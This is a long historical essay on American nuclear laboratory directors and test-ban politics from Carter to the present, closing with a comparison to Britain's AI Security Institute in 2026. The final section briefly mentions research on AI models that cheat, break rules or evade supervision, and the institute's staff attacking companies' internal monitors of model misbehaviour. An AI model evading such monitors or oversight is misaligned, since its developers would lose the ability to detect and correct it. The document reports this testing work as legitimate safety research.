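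The dates support a smaller claim, that the directors very probably helped shorten the proposed treaty from five years to three. Carter wanted five years on May 20, met the directors on June 15, and had a three-year proposal in front of his officials by June 27. Schlesinger was pressing for the same change, so the directors were not solely responsible, but hearing two hours of warnings from the heads of both laboratories surely made Carter easier to persuade.

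Carter did not give up on the ban, however. Burr reports that in September 1978 Carter told Brzezinski he was inclined to go ahead with a three-year treaty and conclude it together with SALT II, the agreement to limit long-range missiles and bombers. A note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for June 1979 describes a handwritten letter that Carter gave Brezhnev just before they signed SALT II, in which he still asked for a comprehensive test ban, with or without Britain. The State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* lists a meeting of his senior officials on the subject as late as July 1980.

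SALT II did more to delay the treaty. It too needed 67 votes in the Senate, and by the autumn of 1978 almost everyone around Carter, including Brown and Schlesinger, wanted it to go first. Brzezinski wondered whether the Soviets would agree to prolong the test-ban talks. The ban's strongest supporters, Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, told Carter in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance* that the Soviets were moving towards the American position on all the major issues and that the next round could probably settle the rest. Even they advised holding a final round in late spring or early summer 1979, partly to avoid complicating the vote on SALT.

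Verification would have caused trouble even without the laboratories. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski warned Carter that the United States had demanded compulsory inspections for more than two decades, that the Senate knew this, and that dropping the demand without a determined effort could be damaging. In December 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Herbert York, a former Livermore director who had become Carter's test-ban negotiator, said afterwards that "all was lost".

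The directors' influence is hard to separate from the other causes. General Jones rested part of the military's case on the directors' opinion. Schlesinger warned in September that a test ban would mean a confrontation with Congress, where opponents were likely to draw on criticism from the Chiefs and the directors. Michael May, another former director of Livermore, attributed an even larger role to the laboratories. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1978), he said that Livermore had felt obliged to tell the Joint Chiefs it would resist a complete ban that the Chiefs were ready to accept. This is doubtful, at least for the Carter years, because the Chiefs' own records show that they were opposing a ban in writing by March 1, 1977, five weeks after Carter's inauguration.

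The directors' opposition shortened the treaty's duration, made it much less attractive, and made Senate approval harder to win. It probably did not decide the outcome. On June 12, 1978, three days before Agnew and Batzel saw Carter, Schlesinger guessed that a treaty would take another 18 to 24 months to enter into force, which meant between December 1979 and June 1980. Even if the process had gone fairly smoothly, the ban might still have been waiting for its final approvals when the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan.

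### The experts who disagreed

In August 1978 Norris Bradbury, J. Carson Mark and Richard Garwin wrote to Carter to contradict the laboratory directors. All three knew the stockpile as well as the directors did. Bradbury had run Los Alamos from 1945 to 1970. Mark had headed its theoretical division for 26 years and had been at Geneva in 1958. Garwin, who drafted the letter, had advised the laboratory since 1950. Hans Bethe endorsed the letter.

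They asked a narrower question than the directors had, which was whether the stockpile could be kept from getting worse if nobody tried to improve it. They answered that it could, for as long as anyone liked. Inspectors already found nearly all faults by taking weapons apart and by firing complete weapons with inert material in place of the plutonium and uranium. It was "exceedingly rare", they wrote, to take a weapon from the stockpile and explode it for assurance, and almost unheard of for an inspection to reveal a fault that only a nuclear test could resolve. To fix a fault, the laboratories could rebuild the part exactly as before, or with a minor change, such as a new protective coating, that experienced people had reviewed. They could also replace the whole explosive with a different one that had already passed its tests.

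The three men also answered practical objections. If a regulator banned a hazardous material, the few workers who needed it could wear sealed plastic suits with their own air supply, which a lightbulb factory could not afford but the nuclear weapons program easily could. The government could buy a supply now of any commercial material that might disappear from the market. They also disputed the historical examples. Designers had fixed a fault in the Polaris missile's warhead by replacing its nuclear system, but they argued that a different surface treatment on one part would have worked as well.

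Kerr answered that, given real pressures and fallible human nature, somebody would sooner or later put a new design or a badly reasoned change into the stockpile, and serious unreliability could follow. Both sides knew the physics, and they seem to have disagreed mainly about how people would behave. The letter's signers assumed that the weapons establishment could leave a working design alone and that presidents and Congress would keep paying for inspections, while Kerr assumed that engineers would tinker. He may have understood engineers better, but their tinkering is at least as much a reason for strict rules against it as for continued nuclear testing.

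His historical evidence was weaker. He said the United States had held more than a dozen tests in 30 years to check the quality of the stockpile. When FAS asked whether those tests had been required or only desired, he replied that people had thought them necessary at the time. He conceded that a requirement for the weapons agency might not have been a requirement for the country.

FAS wanted a ban and chose evidence that supported one, but the evidence most damaging to the case against a ban in its June 1978 analysis came from Agnew himself. He had written to Congressman Jack Kemp that he expected the existing weapons to last at least ten years without nuclear tests, provided the laboratories had ample money, any materials they needed and enough non-nuclear testing. Carter was by then proposing a five-year treaty. On a ban of five years, let alone three, Agnew's technical judgement was not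 so far from Bradbury's. FAS added that some doubt about old warheads might even make the world safer, because a surprise attack needs nearly every weapon to work, while a deterrent needs only enough working weapons to make an attacker afraid.

The Joint Chiefs' April 1978 list of minimum testing needs also fits the letter's distinction between keeping weapons and improving them. The first item was finding and fixing faults in existing weapons. The others were replacing old weapons, fitting existing warheads to new missiles and aircraft, adding safety and security features, and checking that weapons would survive nuclear effects, including those of new enemy weapons. A ban would certainly have hampered much of this, which was a serious military objection, but most of the list did not concern reliability.

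The dispute continued after Carter left office. In 1987 Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, examined the classified record at the request of members of Congress and published his findings as *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons During a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban*. Defenders of testing often pointed to 14 types of weapon that had developed problems since 1958. Kidder concluded that these cases had little bearing on the weapons then in service, because the problems came mostly from designs that had entered the stockpile without thorough testing. He judged those in service robust enough for factories to rebuild them without an explosive test. Other Livermore scientists wrote a report to Congress defending the need for tests.

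The letter and Kidder's report both depended on secret knowledge of particular warheads and what had gone wrong with them, which a seismologist or a university physicist would not have had. The four men who wrote the letter had nothing to fear from the laboratories, because Bradbury and Mark had retired and Garwin and Bethe were consultants with careers elsewhere. Kidder was still on Livermore's staff, but a request from Congress gave him a reason to see the files and some cover for what he found in them. Without these few people, Carter would have had no one who could challenge the directors on equal terms. Even so, he received the letter in mid-August, two months after hearing from Agnew and Batzel, when he had already agreed to a three-year ban.

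### Keeping the laboratories staffed

When Mulkin asked about his influence, Agnew said that people in the national laboratories had good credibility because everyone knew they had "nothing personal to gain". He meant money, and he was probably right about that, but the officials who had shaped the treaty in 1978 talked quite openly about what the laboratories stood to lose.

At the meeting on May 2, Brown recommended a declared plan to resume testing, partly because it would make laboratory staff easier to retain. He noted that it would also shift the burden of proof from those who wanted to test again to those who wanted to extend the ban. The group agreed that even explosions equal to a few pounds of TNT would help maintain the laboratories and solve stockpile problems. In September 1979 the Joint Chiefs listed keeping facilities and skilled personnel among the requirements for any test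 ban. Agnew had told Kemp that he saw preserving the ability to design and develop weapons as the most significant reason to continue testing. FAS's editor glossed this in brackets as "the health of the laboratory".

That interpretation is a bit unfair. If confidence in old warheads depends on people with experience of testing, then maintaining the warheads requires keeping those people, and a government that signed a treaty without a plan for them would be careless. But a director who cared only about the nation's security would have said the same thing as one who cared only about his laboratory. Carter couldn't tell from the advice which motive was behind it, which is why advice from people no longer on the laboratories' payroll was so valuable.

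One later episode hints at how the laboratories handled a task that went against their preference. In 1980 Carter approved extra nuclear tests to do more basic research and prepare the laboratories for a ban. Brzezinski and Frank Press, the president's science adviser, told him in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that the laboratories' first proposal was "insufficiently responsive" to those aims. Press had his office convene a panel to review the plan, and the final version adopted most of the panel's recommendations.

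## Joint experiments with the Soviet Union and the bargain over the 1996 treaty

Ten years after Agnew and Batzel went to see Carter, scientists from their laboratories lowered a measuring cable into a hole beside a Soviet nuclear device in Kazakhstan. They were helping the two governments agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously two years later. In 1995, new laboratory directors gave President Clinton the assurance about the stockpile that Agnew and Batzel had refused to give Carter. The laboratories could help an agreement along when they wanted to, though both times the terms suited them.

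### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

The 150-kiloton limit was set more by politics within the American government than by what anyone could measure. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state then raised the figure to 150 because Schlesinger, the defence secretary, would accept nothing lower. The treaty restricted the laboratories' work fairly little, because the limit did not take effect until 1976, which left nearly two years for larger tests. Batzel told the Senate in 1987 that these tests had yielded enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles.

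Both governments planned to check it from abroad, with seismographs. Seismologists convert a tremor's magnitude M into a yield q, in kilotons, with the same kind of formula that fitted the early Nevada shots, plus a correction for the ground beneath each test site:

M = A + B × log q + correction

American seismologists had derived the constants A and B largely from Nevada data, and hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler, so the same bomb causes a stronger tremor there. The Americans had known about this kind of error since 1965, when they fired an 80-kiloton shot in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

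In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the Soviet readings needed a correction, but they recommended one about half as large as the data suggested because they were more worried about underestimating Soviet tests than overestimating them. For the Alaskan shot, the formula was off by a factor of 3.75. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so half the proper correction would have left an error of a factor of √3.75, or about 1.9. If Kazakhstan had behaved like Alaska, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have looked like one of about 290.

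From 1981 to 1990 the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also said that seismology was accurate only to within a factor of two, and a Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that this misreads the statistics. A factor of two means that 95% of the measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion fall between 75 and 300. A 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600, and a country testing in secret could not choose the direction of the error.

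Van der Vink worked for a consortium of university seismologists, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan and wanted a complete ban. They were hardly neutral, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had looked at the same evidence in 1988, and its analysis showed that the Soviet readings fell within the scatter expected if every test had been legal.

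### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1984 President Reagan proposed a different method, called CORRTEX, which measures an explosion at close range. Don Eilers and Don Westervelt of Los Alamos had begun working on it in 1975. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the device and run an electrical cable down it. When the device goes off, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster wave, so scientists who know how that rock behaves under shock can calculate the yield from the speed.

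In practice this takes a good deal of judgement. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. The analyst must also decide which few milliseconds of data to use, a skill that comes from having fired many bombs in many kinds of rock. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, a window of 4.5 milliseconds gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A narrower window brought the average down to 60.

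The Soviet side preferred seismology. Eilers recalled in Los Alamos Science that the delegations mostly looked at each other across the table during a year and a half of sessions in Geneva. In late 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed to try the methods on real explosions at each other's test sites, an exchange that became known as the Joint Verification Experiment. In January 1988, 20 Americans flew to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, where no American had been before, and Soviet specialists visited Nevada later that month. The Soviet hosts let the Americans use their own drilling rig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*, which put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million.

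John Shaner of Los Alamos and Vadim Simonenko of Chelyabinsk-70, the Soviet counterpart to Livermore, worried that their teams might model the rock so differently that they would disagree about the yield. In July they compared their first measurements of how shocks travelled through the Nevada samples, and the results matched closely. The Nevada explosion followed on August 17 and the one in Kazakhstan on September 14. Eilers says that the two sides' yield estimates agreed acceptably both times.

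The figures that reached the press were more embarrassing. The *Washington Post* reported that the American cables had measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismographs, the kind that American officials had called unreliable, had put it at 140 kilotons, which was under the limit. C. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, said the yield was clearly below the threshold. He may well have been right, since the cable readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated error of 30%, but his government had spent years treating similar readings as evidence of Soviet cheating.

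Seismology also did fairly well in Kazakhstan. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used data from four stations within 750 kilometres to estimate the Soviet test's yield at 118 kilotons. Combining different types of wave reduces the error. If each of Z independent measurements is accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three measurements with an error factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismology would do about as well as the cable.

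Calibration requires knowing the true size of some past explosions, and during the negotiations the Soviet government handed over the yields of five earlier tests. In February 1990 the American government stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and wrote only that past evidence had suggested them.

The weapons laboratories' hardest role to replace was protecting secrets. A cable a few metres from a nuclear device can pick up signals that reveal how the device works. Eilers and his colleagues worked with the Russians to design equipment that blocked those signals, which required people who knew what a foreign designer could learn from them. They had reason to be careful, because Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, had shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were faster than the agreement allowed and fast enough to record secret details of a bomb's performance. Eilers thought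 Mikhailov had done it to show off.

The two governments signed new verification terms in June 1990. The Senate approved the threshold treaty on September 25, and it took effect in December. Soviet-trained specialists later measured American tests under it, including one of the last, in 1992.

It is less clear that this brought a complete ban any closer. A cable works only where the tester has announced the explosion and let the other side drill, so it cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow the move towards a ban regarded these limitations "as virtues". In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 seismic stations on Soviet soil, while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there. Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, since the institutions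 that judged whether a ban was verifiable did not want one.

This seems fair as a description of the policy, but a little harsh on the people in the field. Eilers and Mikhailov solved the problem their governments had set them, but solving it still allowed testing to continue.

### Working with the Russian designers

The friendships lasted longer than the dispute. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, quotes Mikhailov as saying that the main result of the experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. In October 1990 Mikhailov invited the American delegation to Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, the closed city where Soviet scientists had built their first bomb. Hecker spent months asking Washington for permission to follow up on the invitation, but made no progress, he says, until the Soviet Union began to collapse and President Bush started to worry that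 its weapons scientists might sell their skills abroad (Hecker 2017).

During the directors' visits in February 1992, Hecker and his hosts drew up a list of joint projects, from preventing the theft of weapons to cleaning up contaminated sites. Hecker later heard that National Security Council staff had declared that the list did not exist and thrown it in the wastebasket. The energy secretary allowed cooperation only in basic science.

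This turned out to be a good place to start, because Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 had both spent decades using explosives to compress magnetic fields to very high strengths. In the early 1980s, one of Pavlovskii's generators so impressed the US Air Force that it had Los Alamos build a copy. Fowler found that the copy worked better than Pavlovskii had reported in one respect and worse in another. Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans had not ordered one from him. When the two laboratories signed their first contracts in October 1992, their scientists had been reading and checking each other's published work for 30 years.

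The designers also had an unusual job in common, which they could discuss with few people outside their two closed communities. One night in Nevada, Mikhailov told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that the work would be harder now that he could put faces to those cities. The designers still remained careful with each other. Fowler remarked that he and Pavlovskii enjoyed talking even though, or perhaps because, each was trying to get information out of the other.

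The first joint experiment took place at Arzamas-16 in September 1993. In June 1994 the laboratories added a programme to guard and keep count of Russian plutonium and enriched uranium. By 1996 its annual budget had grown from $2 million to $45 million, and the number of participating Russian institutes had grown from one to eight. The scientific work also continued. CISAC's *When science brought Americans and Russians together* counts more than 400 joint publications and presentations on high-energy-density physics between 1993 and 2013.

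In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) finds that hardly any of what the West had feared happened. Nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon, and little material or know-how leaked out. Because he started the programme, he naturally thinks well of it. Congress was also spending $400 million a year on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, and the Russian guards and scientists who stayed at their posts, often without pay, probably deserve more of the credit than any American. Still, the plutonium inventories needed foreign experts whom the Russians would admit to their sites, and the Russians already knew the ones from Los Alamos.

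The contacts still depended on the two governments, and they nearly ended when relations worsened in the 2010s. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) describes a provision in that year's defence bill that would bar citizens of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the American laboratories starting in April 2025.

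### The JASON study

In September 1992 Congress halted American nuclear tests for nine months. It permitted up to 15 more before the end of 1996 and none after that unless another country was still testing. Clinton extended the halt and opened talks on a comprehensive ban, but his officials could not agree on how small an explosion had to be to fall outside the ban. The Pentagon wanted small tests allowed so that it could check the stockpile.

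In the summer of 1995 the government put the question to JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise it on defence. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led the study. Richard Garwin, who had drafted the 1978 letter to Carter, took part, as did Seymour Sack and Robert Peurifoy, who had spent their careers on warheads at Livermore and Sandia. They reviewed the test history of every weapon type the United States meant to keep.

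Much of their argument turns on boosting. The first stage of a modern warhead is a hollow plutonium core with a little hydrogen gas inside. As the core implodes and the plutonium begins to split, the gas fuses and releases a burst of neutrons, which split far more plutonium. Without this boost the first stage may be too weak to set off the second. A test that stops short of boosting therefore leaves out the step that designers most want to check. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, considered four sizes of test:

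| Size of explosion | What it could show | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 pounds of TNT | Whether a warhead stays safe if its explosive goes off by accident | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of what happens before boosting | Incomplete and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | Useful, but only if tests continue indefinitely |
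| More than 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a serious fault works | For an emergency, after leaving the treaty |

The panel's reasoning about 500-ton tests most weakened the case for them. These tests would be valuable mainly for checking parts that factories remade years later with different materials or methods. A few tests before the ban began could not check a part made in 2015. The laboratories would have to keep testing for as long as they kept replacing parts, so the comprehensive ban would in practice be another threshold treaty.

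The panel also found that most past faults that needed a nuclear test to resolve came from incomplete design work, as Kidder had found at Livermore eight years earlier. It recommended giving the warheads more margin for error, for example by adjusting the amount of boost gas or replacing it more often, and warned engineers against making "improvements". Kerr had predicted in 1978 that engineers would make them anyway, and the only remedy Drell's panel could offer was self-discipline.

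Both sides of the debate attacked the group. In *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power*, the Heritage Foundation pointed out that Drell had taken the opposite view only three years earlier, and that even his panel thought small tests could add to confidence. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) complained that several members of an earlier JASON study, including Drell, were too close to the Energy Department to count as independent. Mello's complaint is reasonable, but people without such ties would not have seen the files. On August 4, the day the government released the summary, a senator read a passage from it to support spending $50 million on very small tests, and the Senate voted 56 to 44 to keep the money.

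### What Clinton promised

A week later Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1995). The Independent reported that he had overruled his Pentagon advisers. In his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995), Clinton said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the deterrent without testing. He admitted that existing monitors would not reliably detect very small explosions and promised research to improve them.

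The assurance came with conditions. Clinton committed to a large programme of Science Based Stockpile Stewardship and asked Congress to support it for at least a decade. The laboratories would have to certify the stockpile every year. If the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, advised by the directors, told him they could no longer certify a critical type of weapon, he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test. He also promised to maintain modern nuclear laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists.

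Stewardship replaces full nuclear tests with many partial experiments. Technicians take old warheads apart and look for decay. Physicists blow up mock warheads, with a harmless metal in place of the plutonium, and photograph the implosion with powerful X-rays. They also shock small amounts of real plutonium in tunnels in Nevada without starting a chain reaction, as Drell's panel had recommended. Lasers briefly produce some of the temperatures and pressures found inside an exploding bomb. Designers combine the results in computer models of the whole weapon and check the models against the records of more than 1,000 old tests. If a model cannot reproduce an explosion from 1975, they have no reason to trust its forecast for a warhead with a new part.

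Pierce Corden, a former arms control official, notes that the programme partly formalised what the laboratories had been doing while they were still testing, and the signers of the 1978 letter had relied on the same kind of inspections. The computers and the big experimental machines were new, and very expensive. In the late 1990s the programme cost about $4.5 billion a year. A year's nuclear tests had cost between $150 million and $1.2 billion, at the prices the *Los Angeles Times* gave in 1988. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the larger sum also paid for maintaining the warheads and the factories, but the laboratories plainly did not lose money when testing stopped.

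In 1978 the directors had feared that a ban would drive skilled people out of their laboratories, and Clinton now offered a ban that was conditional on keeping them. Drell's panel said openly that the work had to be challenging enough to attract experienced scientists. The condition served a real need, because an untested stockpile requires people who understand it. It also removed the directors' strongest institutional reason to object, which Carter never managed to do.

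Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, along with the leaders or envoys of the four other recognised nuclear powers. In February 1998 the three directors met him at Los Alamos and affirmed their confidence in stewardship, according to testimony in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). Their support was restrained, and Hecker had already said that there was "no substitute for full-systems testing" and that tests would certainly increase his confidence.

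### The Senate vote of 1999

By October 1999 Republican opponents had forced an early vote on the treaty. John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Livermore, and Robinson, the former negotiator who now ran Sandia, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee on October 7. The three directors said that stewardship had a good chance of success if Congress kept paying for it, but that they could not guarantee success. Robinson was the most pessimistic and told the senators that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. The next day the three issued a joint statement that repeated their confidence in the programme and cited the right to withdraw from the treaty.

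Each side cited the part of the laboratory directors' views that supported its case. Opponents said that the country's experts could not promise that its weapons would work. The treaty's supporters replied that the same experts were confident, and that no honest scientist would guarantee a machine forever. The directors had been fairly consistent throughout. A president can act on a judgment that the weapons will probably work, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, which gives a determined minority a strong reason to emphasize the doubt.

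On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51. Burr describes the laboratories' support as "lukewarm" at best. Warmer testimony might have won over a few senators, but hardly the 19 more needed for ratification. Republicans cast 50 of the 51 votes against the treaty, and many of them also doubted that anyone could verify the ban. The administration had barely begun to make its case.

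### The directors' letters

The United States kept to the bargain without the treaty. It still refrained from testing, Congress still paid for stewardship, and the directors still vouched for the stockpile. In December 2002 Congress wrote the yearly review into law. The directors now write their annual letters under a section of the U.S. Code that requires them to assess the "safety, reliability, performance, or military effectiveness" of the weapons in their charge.

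Under the section of the U.S. Code that protects the directors' advice, no one, including representatives of the President, may "take any action against, or otherwise constrain" those who give it. The law applied only to the President's representatives until Congress widened it in 2013.

This protects a director who tells a president that the country must test, or one who tells a president eager to test that there is no need, but it does not protect the staff. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in the journal *Survival* in early 2013 that called nuclear deterrence an outmoded myth. The laboratory later decided that the article contained classified information, and in 2014 it dismissed him, as the Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported. Los Alamos officials said that they had run out of money for his post and that his writing was not a factor. The Center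 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found this hard to believe. Whoever is right, the statute would give little reassurance to a junior expert thinking of contradicting the director, as Kidder did in 1987.

The letters are secret, but the government publishes their general conclusions. In 2024 the Energy Department still reported that the stockpile was safe and reliable and that the directors saw no technical need for an explosive test. Agnew had estimated that the existing weapons would last at least ten years without one, and by 2024 they had gone 32 years.

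## Britain's AI Security Institute

On November 29, 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, sent the prime minister a four-page warning, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The letter is the nearest counterpart in AI to the American laboratory directors' annual letters. The institute is probably the AI safety institute most likely to become a technical authority, a body whose findings governments accept as a basis for negotiating. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Yet in September 2026 the institute could not test one of the world's most powerful models, because Anthropic did not hand the model over and the White House wanted American officials to look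 at it first.

### Origins and the change of name

The institute grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The companies that the institute tests therefore helped persuade the government that testing was needed. The Livermore weapons laboratory had a similar start, since Lawrence and Teller also had a stake in its creation.

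Ministers set out the plan in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the science ministry, DSIT. They called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Eisenhower had responded to Sputnik by bringing scientists closer to the president, and Sunak did something similar. But no Act of Parliament established the institute, which began as a directorate of the ministry with no legal powers of its own.

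The institute kept working on models that misbehave by themselves after its name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, although the new name could have signalled a narrower focus on criminals and hostile states. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, placed a letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament which said that risks might also come "from the models themselves". In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants of a programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. It and its partners had raised £27 million for the programme. Much of what the institute published that year concerned models that cheat, break rules or evade supervision.

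### Staff, computers and money

The institute had taken on 23 researchers by February 2024 and had more than 30 by May. It now has over 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, interim director before de Zoete, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

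The institute's staff know how companies build frontier models because some of them used to do it. Their first-hand knowledge goes out of date, however, because someone who left a company in 2023 only saw how it trained models up to then, whereas a weapons designer at Livermore kept learning from each new test. The institute does not build frontier models itself, but it has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which lets it run large experiments on models whose weights are public.

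The AI Security Institute's staff are civil servants under government pay rules, whereas American weapons designers work for contractors. The institute describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government" and has recruited well so far, though a ministry cannot match what AI companies pay.

The institute may find it harder to keep people than to hire them. In three years it has served three prime ministers from two parties, which is a good sign for its survival, but its leadership has changed quickly, whereas Bradbury ran Los Alamos for 25 years. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the person who oversaw the tests could also explain them to the prime minister. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade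 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government had not yet chosen a new adviser when it announced the move.

The government's 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million out of £2 billion for a national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30. The institute's share averages £60 million a year, close to the £66 million it lists as its annual funding.

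On October 24, 2026, the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). The announcement doesn't say what period the money covers, but it promises £10 million "per year" for research on AI and jobs, so the £120 million is presumably a total. If the institute spends it by 2030, its allocation for the four years rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million. Spread evenly over the last three of those years, the extra £40 million a year would bring the annual budget to a little over £100 million. The prime minister's office later spoke of £500 million in the Budget, but that figure also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

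The institute's £106 million is about $138 million at $1.30 to the pound. Livermore alone receives nearly twice as much for non-proliferation and counterterrorism, a sideline there, and the three weapons laboratories together spend more than a hundred times as much. The gap matters less than it appears to because testing software costs far less than maintaining warheads, but the institute's budget still limits how many models it can study closely at once.

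As part of the Treasury's package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to support a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but a government that accepts that much from two companies may be a little less willing to publish bad news about them.

### What the companies let it see

In the winter of 2023 to 2024, the institute began testing models before their release. It published its first full accounts of such tests in November and December 2024, covering an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It ran both tests with its American counterpart. The developer supplies a working model, sometimes an unfinished one. In 2025, for example, the institute tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether it would act against its users' intentions.

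Some companies have given the institute deeper access. In July 2026 it described how its staff had attacked frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which are meant to detect misbehavior by the companies' own models. Testers cannot do this with access to only the finished product.

All of this depends on voluntary arrangements. The institute calls its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. No law requires companies to supply a model or sets the length of a test, so the company and the institute agree on the terms each time. American and Soviet negotiators, by contrast, specified their joint measurements in such detail that Mikhailov's oscilloscopes violated the terms because they were too fast.

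It is less clear how much the companies tell the institute about how they train their models. The institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches", but this phrase is vague and could describe no more than a briefing by a company's engineers. Such access does not amount to a right to inspect training data, code or records of failed experiments, which somebody would need to find out whether a model had learned to hide an ability.

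The voluntary arrangements worked well until the late summer of 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had both of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. OpenAI was still cooperating. A government spokesperson said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

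The reason came out two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber-security policy. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and was doing this "because they're American companies". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

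This policy makes sense from Washington's side. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is something like a weapon, and the Americans wanted time to patch their own systems. In London, the policy raised fears that frontier reviews would become "the sole province of Washington" (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Dacombe (2026, *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*) called the institute's earlier access "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspected, of the American government.

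On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He had reportedly lobbied for this. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute tested a version of the next release, Claude Mythos 5.2, before Anthropic launched it in November.

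### What the tests have found

The institute's best-known results are on hacking, which it tests in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden piece of text, which proves that it got in. The second kind of test is closer to a real attack. The model has to work through a simulated network, called a cyber range, in a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, so a model that is good at single break-ins can still fail.

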